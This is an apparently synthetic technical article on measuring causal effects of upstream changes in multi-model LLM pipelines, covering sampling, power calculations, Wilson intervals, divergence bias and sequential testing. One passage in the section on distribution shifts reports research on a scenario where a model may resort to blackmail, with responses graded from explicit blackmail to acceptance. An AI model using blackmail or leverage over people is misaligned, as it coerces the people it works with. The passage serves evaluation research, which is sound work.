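# Estimating causal effects from sampled rollouts in pipelines of several language models

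## What an upstream change does when each model's output is sampled

A pipeline of language models is a sequence of two or more model calls in which the text from one call becomes input to the next. One model may plan a task and a second carry it out, or one may draft an answer that another reviews. The draft-and-review pair is common. AFlow, a program that searches automatically for good pipeline designs, converges on it for several benchmarks, according to *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026). A longer example is the retail customer-service agent in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026), which makes four model calls, one each to rewrite the customer's query, plan, route the request and write the reply. An ordinary software tool runs between the last two calls.

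People who build or study these pipelines often change something upstream (earlier in the pipeline), such as an instruction or the choice of model, and want to know how the change affects the final outcome. Each model samples its text, meaning it draws the text at random from a range of possible texts, so the same pipeline can succeed at a task once and fail the next time even if nobody has changed anything. An upstream change therefore makes some outcomes more frequent and others less frequent, rather than replacing one fixed outcome with another. To measure this effect, an experimenter collects rollouts with and without the change, where each rollout is a complete sampled run from a given starting point to an outcome.

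### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and feeds the longer text back in, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, and *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) takes that product as the definition of a language model:

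P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

All the randomness in this process comes from sampling the tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats the logits as a deterministic computation and the random noise as a separate input, so the same noise always gives the same text. An early draw still affects much of the text that follows, because every later probability depends on it. A planner that happens to open with "First, check the database" will usually produce a different plan from one that opens with "Ask the user".

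Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values make likely tokens even more likely, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token at each position. It gives one text, though not always the most probable one, because a likely first token can be followed by many different continuations that are each unlikely. Temperature 0 should be equivalent to greedy decoding, but on hosted models it does not guarantee identical outputs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, traces the variation to floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions affects the result, and to server code whose calculations depend on how many requests it processes together.

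Experimenters also can't always choose the sampling settings. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran open-weight reasoning models at temperature 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. But according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a request with any non-default temperature or top-p returns an error. A user in the developer-forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes a similar message from OpenAI's interface, which accepted only the default temperature of 1. Experimenters using models like these have to sample at the provider's settings and can't use greedy decoding.

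### The text boundary between models

The executor receives the planner's text, but not the computation or probabilities behind it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) points out that a text message exposes only the sampled symbols and discards the alternatives. A planner that gave plan A a probability of 0.51 and one that gave it 0.99 pass on the same words whenever both draw plan A. If the text is the only link between the planner and executor, an upstream change can affect the executor only by changing which texts it receives and how often.

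Activation patching also cannot trace an effect past the sampling step. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal activation (the numbers that some component of the network computes) from one run of a model into another and measures how the output probabilities change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual score as the share of the gap between the two runs that the copied activation closes. The method works within a single forward pass, which is one execution of the network. Applied to a planner, it could show that some component raises the probability of plan A, but not what the executor then does, because the executor reads a sampled text and processes it with its own weights and prompt. Finding that out requires sampling the text and running the executor on it, usually many times.

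Some experimental pipelines pass internal states from one model to the next without turning them into words. In these pipelines, Zhang and Emu patch the message as it enters the receiving model. When models exchange text, the nearest equivalent is to move words instead of activations. Macar and colleagues did this within a single model. They copied part of its written reasoning into a new prompt, sampled 100 continuations and recorded the distribution of answers.

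### Interventions, arms and the average effect

An intervention is a deliberate change to one input, message or model, followed by a re-run of everything after it. Let X be the thing that changes and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 for a success. Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x) means that the experimenter sets X to x and lets the rest of the pipeline respond. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* uses do(Mᵢ = v) to mean fixing the output of the i-th model call at the text v and re-running the calls after it. Shah applies the notation to single steps of an agent's run, where an experimenter can force an action, replace what a tool returned, edit the message history, swap the model from that step onward, or resample the step. Because the later steps involve sampling, each of these operations produces a distribution of outcomes, P(Y | do(X = x)), and a single re-run is one draw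 from it.

Setting X to a value is different from observing that value in the logs. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a router, a component that picks a model for each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may do worse in the logs only because its queries were harder. The logs give P(Y | X = x), the failure rate among the queries the router sent to model x, but the causal question is what the failure rate would be if every query went to that model. An edited instruction would look bad in the logs for the same reason if an engineer tried it only on difficult tasks.

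A comparison therefore has two arms: rollouts with the intervention and rollouts without it, on the same tasks. The average effect is the difference between the expected outcomes,

average effect = E[Y | do(X = x′)] − E[Y | do(X = x)],

where x is the original value and x′ the new one. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, each expectation is simply a failure rate. Frauen and colleagues write the same quantity as E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], with Y(a) for the outcome under system choice a, and they count changes to prompts, routers and retrievers (components that fetch documents) among such choices. The message value in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* has this form as well: the receiving model's accuracy when it sees the upstream message, minus its accuracy when the experimenter hides the message.

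### A planner and an executor

In an invented pipeline that illustrates the definitions, a planner reads an instruction and writes plan A with probability 0.6 or plan B with probability 0.4. An executor then tries to carry out the plan without seeing the instruction. It fails with probability 0.10 after plan A and 0.45 after plan B. Editing the planner's instruction raises the probability of plan A to 0.9. The executor is unchanged, so its two failure probabilities stay the same.

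The failure rate in each arm is the average of those two probabilities, weighted by how often each plan occurs:

Original instruction: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24

Edited instruction: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135

The average effect on the chance of failure is 0.135 − 0.24 = −0.105, a fall of 10.5 percentage points. The edit moves 0.3 of the probability from plan B to plan A, and switching from B to A lowers a run's chance of failure by 0.35, which gives the same fall, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.

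Suppose that someone who does not know these probabilities runs the pipeline once with each instruction. If the draws are independent, the chance that the original run fails and the edited run succeeds is 0.24 × 0.865, or about 0.21. The chance of the opposite result, in which the edit appears to break a working pipeline, is 0.76 × 0.135, or about 0.10. In the remaining 69% of cases, both runs end alike and the edit appears to do nothing. When the runs differ, the difference points the wrong way about one time in three. Sampling alone can produce these misleading results, and it takes a couple of hundred rollouts per arm to detect a fall of this size in the failure rate with any reliability.

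### Three questions about one change

The fall of 0.105 is the change in the average outcome. An operator who runs the pipeline ten thousand times on tasks like this one can expect about 1,050 fewer failures, and may not need to know more. The average does not show how the distribution over the four combinations of plan and result changed.

| Plan and result | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
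|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.540 | 0.810 |
| A, failure | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| B, success | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| B, failure | 0.180 | 0.045 |

The edit raises failures after plan A from 6 runs in 100 to 9, and their share of all failures from a quarter to two thirds. If plan A fails by deleting the wrong file and plan B fails by timing out, the edit could do more harm even though fewer runs fail.

How the whole distribution shifts is thus a separate question that needs a different measure. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model may resort to blackmail and sorted its responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distributions over these categories with and without a given sentence in the model's reasoning. The divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.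 It detects shifts between any of the categories but has no sign, so it does not show whether a change is for the better or worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, whether to interview a job candidate, they instead used a signed difference in rates.

People also ask what would have happened in one particular run. For example, if a rollout with the original instruction drew plan B and failed, would it have succeeded with the edited instruction? Running the edited pipeline doesn't answer this because, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress, an intervention yields only new samples, unrelated to the original run. They also stress that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about a single run. The answer therefore depends on exactly how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, which can't be determined from the two failure rates. It is easy to ask this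 kind of question without noticing. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* defines "substitution" as a case in which the receiving model would have been right without the message but adopts the message's wrong answer after reading it. If that model samples its answers, one run with the message and one without can't establish substitution, because the answers might have differed through sampling alone.

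### The effect belongs to a configuration

With an executor that fails 20% of the time after either plan, the edited instruction still raises the share of plan A from 0.6 to 0.9, but its average effect is zero. The figure of −0.105 therefore depends on the instruction together with this planner, this executor, their prompts, their temperatures and the tools they can call.

A real chain behaves in the same way. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had three commercial models judge in turn whether an official should lose office, using 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns. Each model passed its stance, on a scale from −1 to +1, and its reason to the next. In one arm the first model also read ten real social-media comments, most of them in favour of recall; in the other no model read them. The comments shifted the first model's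 stance by +0.171, the second's by +0.105 and the third's by +0.078, averaged over cases and over nine line-ups of the models. The first shift was +0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, +0.17 when GPT-4.1 did and +0.07 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The study used one random seed, and the Gemini figure is not statistically significant, so this fourfold range is better evidence that models differ than of how much they differ.

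The effect of an upstream change also depended on what the later models received. When Hsu and colleagues removed the written reason and forwarded only the numbers, the later models' average drift from their own reading of the evidence dropped from +0.097 to +0.021. Letting every model see the comments, instead of only the first model, raised the downstream shift by 0.032. In Zhang and Emu's experiments with internal-state messages, the sign of an effect was unstable. On school mathematics problems, the problem-specific content of a message raised accuracy by 5.17 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it by 2.29 points with the 8-billion-parameter version, though the second estimate rests on only 60 problems.

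An effect has a definite meaning only if everything apart from the intervention is the same in both arms. Zhang and Emu hold fixed the receiver's context, weights, prompt template and decoding procedure, along with all the computation after it. The control arm also has to be the full pipeline. Hsu and colleagues found no difference between line-ups of models when they compared each chain with the same chain minus the comments. The line-ups did differ (p = 0.002) when they compared each model with its own solitary judgement. They attribute this to how the chains relay opinions even without comments.

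## How many rollouts one comparison needs

The planner example needs a couple of hundred rollouts per arm because each rollout gives very little information, only a success or a failure. The arithmetic is simplest when an experimenter tests one intervention on one task and all the rollouts are independent. Rollouts that share a prefix are not independent, and an experimenter who tests several tasks also has to divide the budget between tasks and rollouts.

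### The standard error of a difference

If an arm fails with probability p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages and, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, set out for evaluations of language models, the variances of two independent samples add. The square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated effect and the true one:

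SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

In the running example, the failure rate is p₁ = 0.24 with the original instruction and p₂ = 0.135 with the edited one, so the variances are 0.1824 and 0.1168. With 100 rollouts per arm, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.2992/100), or about 0.055. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here ±0.107, which is slightly more than the effect itself. Even an experimenter who observed exactly the true fall of 0.105 would report an interval from −0.212 to +0.002, which is consistent with the edit removing nearly nine tenths of the failures or none of them.

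### From the standard error to a sample size

The usual test declares an effect when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the intervention does nothing, this happens in 5% of experiments. Call the threshold z_a. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate lands beyond the threshold only half the time. For the test to succeed in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, because a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.80. Call this second number z_b. The probability of detecting a real effect is the power of the test, and the requirement is d = (z_a + z_b) × SE, where d is the size of the effect. Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives the number of rollouts in each arm:

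n = (z_a + z_b)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For the running example this is 2.80² × 0.2992 / 0.105², or 213 rollouts per arm. Raising the power to 90% changes z_b to 1.28 and the answer to 286. Smaller experiments do considerably worse, as the same normal approximation shows:

| Rollouts per arm | Half-width of the 95% interval | Chance of detecting the fall | Average estimated fall when detected |
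|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.214 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.152 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.107 | 48% | 0.15 |
| 213 | 0.073 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 97% | 0.11 |

As the last column shows, with 25 rollouts per arm an estimate must exceed 0.214 to count as significant, so any experiment that detects the true fall of 0.105 will overestimate it by at least a factor of two. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that small studies miss most real effects and exaggerate those they find. Jarmak also advises against computing power afterwards from the observed effect, which mostly restates the p-value. Power computed this way rises with the observed effect, whatever the true effect is.

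Because d is squared in the formula, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed. If the edit had lowered the failure rate only to 0.1875, a fall of 0.0525, the experiment would need about 950 rollouts per arm. That is a little more than four times 213 because the second failure rate is now nearer to one half, where outcomes vary most. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives figures for coding agents that follow the same rule. At the median run-to-run variation observed in the paper, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run is a pass over a benchmark of 500 tasks, so 36 runs amount to 18,000 rollouts per agent.

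The formula requires failure rates that nobody knows before the experiment. An experimenter can assume the worst case, a rate of one half in both arms, which raises the number of rollouts needed to detect a difference of 0.105 to 356 per arm. Alternatively, the experimenter can estimate the rates from a pilot. Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement-learning research to use at least 20 runs, but 20 runs are a weak basis for planning. Five failures in 20 rollouts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%, and over that range the number of rollouts needed to detect a fall of 0.105 varies from 76 to 342 per arm.

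When the budget is fixed, experimenters can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect. With 100 rollouts per arm and an original failure rate of 24%, the smallest fall that the experiment would detect four times in five is 14.5 points. A null result is therefore only weak evidence against a smaller effect. For experimenters who care more about the size of an effect than about detecting it, the width of the interval is a better target. In the running example, estimating the effect to within ±0.05 takes about 460 rollouts per arm.

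### Testing many steps

Suppose a pipeline has 20 steps and the experimenter wants to know which of them affect the outcome. If none does, 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one significant result 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Ranking the steps by estimated effect has the same problem. With 100 rollouts per arm and a failure rate of 24% in every arm, the largest of the 20 estimated effects is typically about 0.13 in absolute value, which is more than the real effect in the running example.

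The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each step must pass at the 0.25% level, and because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, it stays at or below 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent. The threshold z_a rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the formula then gives

n = (3.02 + 0.84)² × 0.2992 / 0.105² ≈ 405 rollouts per arm.

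Each arm needs a little under twice as many rollouts for 20 tests as for one, but the number of arms increases the total more. Twenty comparisons with separate controls have 40 arms and need about 16,200 rollouts. If every intervention starts from the same point and is compared with the same unchanged pipeline, they can share one control arm, which reduces the total to 21 arms and about 8,500 rollouts.

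An experimenter can save rollouts by screening the steps with fewer rollouts each, then testing the most promising step on fresh rollouts at the ordinary 5% level. Reusing the screening data in the final estimate tends to overstate the effect, because the step was selected partly by chance. Screening with too few rollouts may also discard a step that has a real effect.

### Rare outcomes and small counts

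An operator may care whether plan A ever deletes the wrong file, even if it does so very rarely. The probability that a failure with rate p never appears in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still about 5% when p is 0.03 and n is 100. Seeing no failures in 100 rollouts therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. This bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure.

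Comparing two rare rates takes even more rollouts. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 rollouts per arm, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. The number grows because d², the squared difference between the rates, shrinks faster than the variance as failures become rarer.

The normal interval is also at its worst here. This interval, also called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval is a single point. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in model output, reports a case at the other extreme, where 180 failures in 180 attempts give a Wald interval from 100% to 100%. With small counts above zero, the interval can extend below 0%. For example, two failures in 20 rollouts give −3% to 23%.

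The trouble comes from treating the observed rate as though it were the true one when estimating the variance. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each candidate rate p with its own variance. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the form that D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend for repeated rollouts of agents that operate a computer:

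centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

The interval's centre moves towards one half, though less as n grows, and its limits always stay between 0 and 1. Two failures in 20 now give an interval of 3% to 30%, and the 180 failures in 180 attempts give 97.9% to 100%. For no failures in 100 rollouts, the upper limit is 3.7%. This is higher than the earlier 3% mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

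Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions the nominal 95% normal interval did so 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size. These figures are averages over all success rates, and Wilson intervals can still miss the true rate too often when the event is very rare. If the true failure rate is 0.17%, about 16% of experiments with 100 rollouts contain at least one failure. A single failure puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 0.18%, above the true rate, so the interval's coverage is only about 84%. For a rare and serious failure it makes sense to use the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees its coverage, although Bowyer and colleagues consider it too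 wide for general use.

A comparison needs an interval for the difference, which Newcombe's method computes by combining the limits of the two arms' Wilson intervals. With four failures in 30 rollouts in one arm and none in 30 in the other, the normal interval for the change runs from −0.255 to −0.012. It excludes zero partly because it assigns no uncertainty to the arm without failures. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.297 to +0.006, so the apparent improvement is no longer significant. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation that takes a few lines of code. It draws a plausible failure rate for each arm from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + successes, subtracts one rate from the other, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the differences.

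### Distances between distributions

If nothing has changed, the estimated signed difference in failure rates is positive as often as negative and averages zero over many experiments. A distance can't be negative, so when the true distance is zero, sampling error can only push its estimate up. This bias affects both the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the category probabilities.

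For two identical distributions the size of the bias follows from a short derivation. Let p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ be the observed shares of category i in the two arms, and pᵢ its true probability in both. When the shares are close to pᵢ, a second-order expansion gives

KL(p̂ ‖ q̂) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ

With n rollouts per arm, the expected value of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Each category then contributes (1 − pᵢ)/n, which sums to (k − 1)/n over k categories.

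Standard results for a single sample agree with this. *Inference via Randomized Test Statistics* (2021) covers a family of statistics that includes the log-likelihood ratio, which is 2n times the divergence between one sample and a known distribution. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1, so the expected divergence for one sample is (k − 1)/2n. The Miller–Madow correction, which *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) describes for estimates of entropy, is the same quantity. Adding a second sample of equal size doubles the expected divergence to (k − 1)/n.

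With six categories and 100 rollouts per arm, the estimated divergence between two arms that do not differ averages 5/100 = 0.05 nats, and about one such comparison in twenty exceeds 0.11. The true divergence between the failure rates of 0.24 and 0.135 is 0.04, so with six categories an edit with no effect could produce a larger estimate. Total variation is also above zero on average when the arms do not differ. For six equally likely categories its estimate averages about 0.13, and this shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

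The approximation requires every category to be common enough to appear several times in each arm. If a category occurs in the first arm but never in the second, the estimated KL divergence is infinite. With 100 rollouts per arm, this happens to a category of probability 1% in about 23% of experiments. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) finds that the direct estimate has infinite bias for this reason. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend partly on the constant. When many counts are close to zero, (k − 1)/n is also unreliable.

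*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences in a model's reasoning matter, draws 100 rollouts with a given sentence and 100 without it, then takes the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers. Its main measure keeps only the rollouts in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. With k possible answers and n₁ and n₂ rollouts in the two arms, the expected divergence under no effect is (k − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If there are six possible answers and only 40 of the 100 replacements qualify, it rises from 0.05 to nearly 0.09. Sentences with few qualifying replacements therefore tend to look more important than others, even if their true influence is the same. This bias matters little when the measured divergence is around 1, but it makes up most of a measured divergence of 0.1.

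One remedy is a permutation test. The experimenter pools the rollouts from both arms, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the distance and repeats this many times. The resulting spread shows what distances to expect if the intervention has no effect. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) applies this calibration to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, and has the same upward bias. The paper also considers a centred estimate due to Papp and Sherlock, which requires extra rollouts for a second, independent control arm. This estimate subtracts the distance between the two controls from the distance between control and treatment. If the intervention does nothing, the two distances have the same expected value, so the estimate averages zero.

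### Adding rollouts until the result is significant

The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. If an experimenter sees a promising but inconclusive result after 100 rollouts per arm, runs 50 more and tests again, the rate rises because sampling error could produce a significant result at either test. An experimenter who tests at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result has a false-positive rate of about 19%. With no limit on the number of tests, they will eventually get a significant result even if the intervention does nothing.

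*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates survey experiments in which every true effect is zero. Running a conventional test after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced far more false positives than the nominal 5%, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%. Repeatedly testing rollouts inflates false positives by the same mechanism. Ordinary confidence intervals are also affected, because they guarantee their coverage only at a sample size fixed beforehand, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

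Group sequential tests allow a planned number of looks at the data and compensate with a stricter threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's version, which uses the same threshold at every look, to model evaluation. For five looks, the threshold is 2.41 instead of 1.96. This raises the maximum sample in the running example from 213 to about 262 rollouts per arm, though an experiment with a clear result ends well before that. The method assumes independent observations, enough of them for the normal approximation, and a number of looks fixed in advance. Adding a sixth look after five inconclusive ones raises the false positive rate, but stopping early because the money has run out does not.

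Other methods let the experimenter check the results after every rollout. In one that suits the two-arm comparison, the experimenter runs one rollout from each arm at a time and keeps a score that starts at 1. If the original instruction fails and the edited one succeeds, the experimenter multiplies the score by 1 + λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The opposite result multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the edit has no effect, the two unequal results are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is 1. A non-negative score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the experiment runs. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand financial charts, uses a rule of this kind because runs on commercial interfaces often end early due to cost. Its score is an e-value, a measure of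 evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect.

To test for changes in both directions at the 5% level, the experimenter keeps a second score with the multipliers reversed and waits for either to reach 40. In the running example, the best value of λ is 0.34, and the score then needs a little over 200 pairs on average. That is about as many as the fixed design needs, but individual experiments vary widely around the average, and finding the best λ requires knowing the true failure rates. In practice the experimenter chooses λ from earlier pairs, which requires additional rollouts. λ must never depend on the pair about to be scored. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulates a seemingly similar shortcut, refitting a likelihood ratio to the data by maximum likelihood. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a fair coin, each checked continuously for up to 500 tosses, the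 refitted ratio reached 20 in 22.5% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a valid score.

A confidence sequence extends the idea from testing to estimation. It keeps one such score for each candidate value of the quantity of interest and discards a candidate when its score reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. The remaining values form an interval at each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar build confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to choose which question to ask next. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules. At any given sample size, a confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval because it has to remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

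An experimenter can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends sampling once a Bayesian credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine test settings it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and the truncated scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule doesn't favour significant results, but it can stop too early when events are rare, because a run of identical outcomes narrows the interval before the first exception appears. Pilditch therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so a separate analysis examines this safeguard. It applies only near zero, so an experimenter looking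 for rare failures in a pipeline that nearly always succeeds would have to score failure as 1 to trigger it.

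## Repeated runs of pipelines that nobody changed

Running an unchanged pipeline several times on the same input shows how much its outcomes vary before anyone intervenes. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) did this in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, using a system deployed at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. Its language model decides what to search for and how many searches to run in parallel, reads the results, and either searches again or writes an answer. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and decoding settings. Each question has one documentation page that answers it, and a run counts as a hit if it retrieves that page.

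### Tasks that vary and tasks that don't

Over all 7,390 runs, the hit rate was 61.5%. The system found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5% (about 137 questions), and in none for 30.6%. On those 137 questions, it succeeded in 57% of runs.

Only 137 of the 739 questions gave mixed results, so the estimated standard deviation of the hit rate for one pass through all the questions is at most about 0.8 percentage points. It would be 1.8 points if every question had a 61.5% chance of a hit.

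Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found mixed results on a larger share of tasks. Their benchmark tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered user played by a language model, which makes 32 test cases. In five runs of one configuration of the model GLM-5.1, 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed some runs and failed others. These unstable cases are half of the total, though Podivilov and colleagues call them a small set. The variation is still somewhat concentrated, because about 25 cases would have given mixed results if all 32 had shared the average pass rate of 72.5%.

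In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents long office tasks in real business software, resetting the software before each run. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1 in three runs. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Across four models, the best of three runs beat a single run by about 8 points on average. That gain could come from moderate variation on every task, with a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points, or from much larger variation on a few tasks. Shi and colleagues argue that scores vary most on complex tasks, but they support this with individual cases and do not report what share of tasks had varying scores.

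The share of tasks with mixed results also depends on the number of runs. A task with a 95% success rate has a 10% chance of mixed results in two runs and a 40% chance in ten. For this reason, *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For a task with success rate p, the expected share is 2p(1 − p) however many runs there are.

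A model's score can stay the same across runs even when its behaviour changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 clinical tasks, in which an agent reads patient records and may order tests, drugs or referrals. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the runs took different paths on all 50 tasks, but the pass-or-fail verdict changed on only 21. The model placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. On 22 of those 43 tasks, all five runs still failed. An intervention that only changed which wrong order the agent placed would not change this score.

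### Finding where two runs first differ

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the step at which runs of the same question diverge. Ten runs of a question form 45 pairs, so the full set of questions gives 33,255 pairs. They used a language model to classify the two answers in each pair as equivalent or not, and set aside the pairs classified as equivalent. For the other 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, they aligned the records of the two runs and assigned each pair to the first step at which the runs acted differently.

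Some comparisons are exact, such as whether both runs loaded the same document collections or issued the same number of searches. To compare the wording of searches and reasoning, the procedure turns each text into a list of word counts and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. When two runs issue equally many searches, the procedure pairs off the most similar searches first and then scores the runs by their least similar pair. The runs count as different in retrieval if the score is below 0.40, and in reasoning if it is below 0.45.

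| First difference between the runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or document collections loaded | 476 | 5.9% |
| Retrieval, all rounds | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| (of which: number of parallel searches in the first round) | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| Reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Additional steps in one run | 990 | 12.2% |
| Generation (final text only) | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

In 185 of those pairs, the two generated answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact. For example, one answer said that users cannot reset a production sandbox, and the other said that they can.

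The shares depend on the cut-offs. The retrieval group includes 823 pairs with no clearly different step, placed there only because the overall similarity of their searches lies between 0.40 and 0.85. Above 0.85, a pair counts as generation. Moving all 823 pairs to generation would lower retrieval's share to 33.8% and raise generation's to 28.1%. Gupta and colleagues did not test other cut-offs, and they did not report checking the equivalence judge against human readers. Counting parallel searches requires no similarity score, but the share assigned to their number still depends on which pairs the judge set aside.

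The shares are also based on pairs of runs rather than questions, so a few very unstable questions can have a large influence on the table. If one run out of ten gives a different answer from the rest, the question contributes 9 differing pairs. If the runs split evenly between two answers, it contributes 25, and if all ten answers differ, it contributes 45.

### Why the first difference may not be the cause

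Gupta and colleagues conclude that retrieval planning is the main cause of inconsistency between runs, although they add that nobody has yet tested whether constraining it would help. The conclusion does not follow from the table, because an early difference between runs can be harmless and a later one can cause the inconsistency.

Suppose the planner in the running example begins every plan with "Sure" or "Okay", with equal probability, and this word does not affect anything that follows. As before, the planner chooses plan A with probability 0.6 under the original instruction, and the executor fails 10% of the time after plan A and 45% of the time after plan B. An experimenter compares pairs of runs and assigns each pair to the first point where the two runs differ.

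| First difference | Pairs with different results | Pairs with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 50% | 50% |
| Plan | 30% | 20% |
| Executor's text, or no difference | 20% | 30% |

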